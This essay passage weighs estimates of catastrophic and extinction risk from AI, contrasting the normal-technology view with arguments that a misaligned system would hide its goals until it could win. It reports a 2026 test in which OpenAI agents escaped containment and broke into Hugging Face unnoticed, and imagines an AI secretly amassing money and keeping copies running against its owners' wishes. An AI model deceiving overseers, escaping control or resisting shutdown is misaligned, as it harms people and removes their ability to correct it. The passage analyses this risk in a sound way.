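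Other estimates are for different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a loss of 100 billion dollars or a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, was enough to count as catastrophic.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate beside two similar-sounding ones that are not comparable to it.

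| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.4% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
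| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Williams works at OpenAI. People inside AI companies know the technology well, but those with extreme views are more likely to make headlines, so three individuals' views can't substitute for a survey. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

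### Is AI a normal technology?

Much of the disagreement is over whether AI belongs with earlier inventions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that it does in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI with electricity, so by "normal" they didn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow spread of those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI, particularly in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

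Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can't do much harm unless people give it access to money, machines or weapons, and people don't usually trust a system with important decisions if it has failed at minor ones. Auditors, access limits and automatic shut-offs can restrain a system even if its goals are faulty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and would rather make societies resilient to many kinds of harm.

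The usual reply is that AI is different because no earlier invention could plan, deceive or improve itself. Critics call this reply self-sealing. If someone cites the safe record of past inventions, believers say that superintelligence is outside the sample. If someone names an obstacle, they say that a sufficiently intelligent system would get round it. Since nobody has specified the system, believers can suppose that it differs from any precedent in whatever way they need. No observation of present AI could then count against the danger, so belief in it would be a dogma by the criterion that applied to Lyell and Schuchert.

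This criticism is fair against anyone who argues that way, but it doesn't show that AI is like other inventions. Televisions never automated intellectual work, but they had no means of doing it, so their record is little evidence about whether AI will. A difference can justify taking a case out of a reference class if someone says in advance what the difference is and why it matters. Steinhardt does this by naming copying, adaptation and coordination.

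In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training would give an AI system goals that only resembled what its makers wanted. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI system performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't yet read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, though humans went on to invent contraception. They argue that a system much more capable than people could pursue its goals at people's expense, and would have reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because it would kill them.

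The argument has at least four steps. Somebody builds a system far more capable than people, the system has goals that its makers did not intend, nobody corrects it in time, and it kills everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. If each is 90 per cent, the product is about 66 per cent. At two-thirds each it is about 20 per cent, and at 50 per cent each about 6 per cent. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that extinction was "the most likely outcome", so he must be confident about all four steps.

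Critics find the last step especially vague. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Soares suggested that an AI system might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that assembling a virus depends on temperature, sequence and surroundings, and fails if one piece is out of place. His objection makes a system less likely to succeed at its first attempt. It is weaker against a system that could run thousands of experiments, though these would also give people more chances to notice.

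### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to end suddenly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive each of these, but together they weaken its ability to recover until it collapses from a shock it could once have withstood. The harms build up slowly even if the collapse is fast, as stress builds up on a locked fault before it slips.

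In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a route to catastrophe without a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Some states that live on oil revenue may be a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. A firm that kept human managers might lose to one that didn't, so people could give up control step by step without any AI system trying to take it.

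David Krueger, a co-author, made the point more briefly in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). As AI automates more of society, he said, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Whether people could take that power back is much harder to judge. Voters have reversed other bad arrangements, but they did so in economies that needed their labour.

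The speed of a change and the severity of its result are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | People can recover | People can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI error shuts down a power grid for a week | An AI system releases a virus that kills everyone |
| Gradual | Office jobs disappear over 20 years and new ones replace them | Institutions stop responding to people over 50 years |

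Therefore, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, they may be wrong that it will be safe. Rapid progress would not prove that catastrophe is near either, since it can stop at a level people can manage.

Speed affects the chance of a bad result, because people need time to notice a problem and respond. Optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed about this. But the survey counted only catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which left out gradual disempowerment. A respondent could therefore give a low probability of catastrophe and still think there is a high probability that humanity loses control.

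### A mixture of two models

Someone who can't decide between the normal-technology view and the new-cause view can give each a weight, multiply each weight by the risk under that view, and add the results.

The following numbers are illustrative, and the outcome is human extinction by 2070. Suppose that a record-based model, which treats AI like earlier threats, gives a risk of 0.03 per cent, the lower of Freitas-Groff's averages. A new-cause model gives 20 per cent, which is what the four-step argument gives at two-thirds per step. If she puts a weight of 0.9 on the first model and 0.1 on the second, the total is

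$$0.9 \times 0.0003 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 per cent. Almost 99 per cent of this comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. If the record-based risk were zero, the answer would still be 2 per cent. More research into the safety record of past inventions would therefore hardly change the total unless it also changed the weights.

Now suppose she learns something that is four times more likely under the new-cause model. By Bayes' rule, the weight of that model becomes

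$$\frac{0.1 \times 4}{0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.31$$

and the total risk rises to about 6 per cent. Evidence of the same strength in the other direction would lower the weight to about 0.03 and the total to about 0.6 per cent.

| Weight on the new-cause model | Total if that model gives 5% | Total if it gives 20% | Total if it gives 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.83% |
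| 10% | 0.53% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |

The table shows how two people can accept the same record of past inventions and still reach totals of 0.08 per cent and 40 per cent, because they disagree about how likely the new-cause model is and how dangerous AI would be if that model were true.

Even the low totals may be too high to ignore. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species. The record-based figure of 0.03 per cent is 3,000 times higher.

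Price's rule concerns how seriously to take a risk and doesn't make the risk more probable. It also doesn't determine which precaution to choose, since a precaution may be costly or dangerous itself. People who agree about the probability can still disagree about how much risk to accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of American global leadership in AI. A respondent who cares less about leadership might tolerate much less risk.

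### Can evidence settle the weights?

Some critics doubt that the weights will ever converge. The new-cause model predicts no catastrophe until AI passes some level of ability, and the normal-technology model predicts none either. Until then, each year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under both models, so the likelihood ratio stays close to one and everyone keeps the prior they started with.

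Other evidence may not help if the two sides interpret it differently. Suppose an AI system finds thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A pessimist sees a dangerous ability, while an optimist sees programmers repairing the flaws before criminals find them, so the same event could make them disagree more.

Defenders of such estimates reply by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no base rate for impacts, but they know enough physics to predict the result. Similarly, people could learn about the danger from AI by studying how training works, how companies behave and what agents can do, without waiting for a catastrophe.

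The critics answer that the inhabitants agree about gravity, so each new measurement of the object's path brings their estimates closer together, while people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Geologists once disagreed about whether anything could move a continent, and magnetic stripes on the sea floor settled the matter because the rival theories made different predictions about them. The two sides of the AI debate need to find something similar on which their predictions differ, and which could be observed before a catastrophe.

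In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported on 11 weeks that four of its researchers had spent at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, by scores on well-specified tests, and that the speedup was mostly due to AI helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the first step of the argument, a system far more capable than people, is more likely to happen soon. It isn't evidence about what goals such a system would have.

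Unauthorised actions by AI agents bear on the second and third steps. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to escape the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening. So optimists can no longer say that such behaviour occurs only in simulations.

But the normal-technology model also predicts accidents and poor security. Suppose an incident like this was 80 per cent likely by now under the new-cause model and 40 per cent likely under the normal-technology model. The likelihood ratio of 2 then raises the weight of the new-cause model from 10 to about 18 per cent and the total risk from 2 to about 3.7 per cent. These figures are guesses too, but they show that an alarming event can be fairly weak evidence if it was likely under both models.

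The agents were also pursuing a task that people had given them, and breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, despite his estimate for the next decade, says the risk from today's models is low. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the break-in, which is the kind of correction optimists expect after a warning. Pessimists can point out that the pause was one company's decision, and that the Trump administration, according to Axios, regards slowing down as a threat in itself.

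Several incidents of this kind wouldn't be independent evidence if they had a common cause, such as similar training methods or badly designed tests. Someone who treated three related incidents as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 4 for each, would multiply the odds by 64. That would raise the weight of the new-cause model from 10 to 88 per cent and the total risk to about 18 per cent. If the three incidents had the same cause, the right factor might be closer to 4 than to 64.

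The two sides would learn more from an event if they agreed beforehand what it would mean. They might agree that an AI system which secretly acquired 100 million dollars and kept copies of itself running against its owners' wishes would count in favour of the new-cause model. They would also have to agree on how many years without such an event would count against the model, and how capable AI systems would have to be during those years.

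Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept the second half of that bargain, because they expect a dangerous system to hide its intentions until it can win, which would make good behaviour weak evidence of safety. They would then need to name other evidence that could change their minds, such as a method that let engineers read a system's goals directly and predict how it would act in untested situations.
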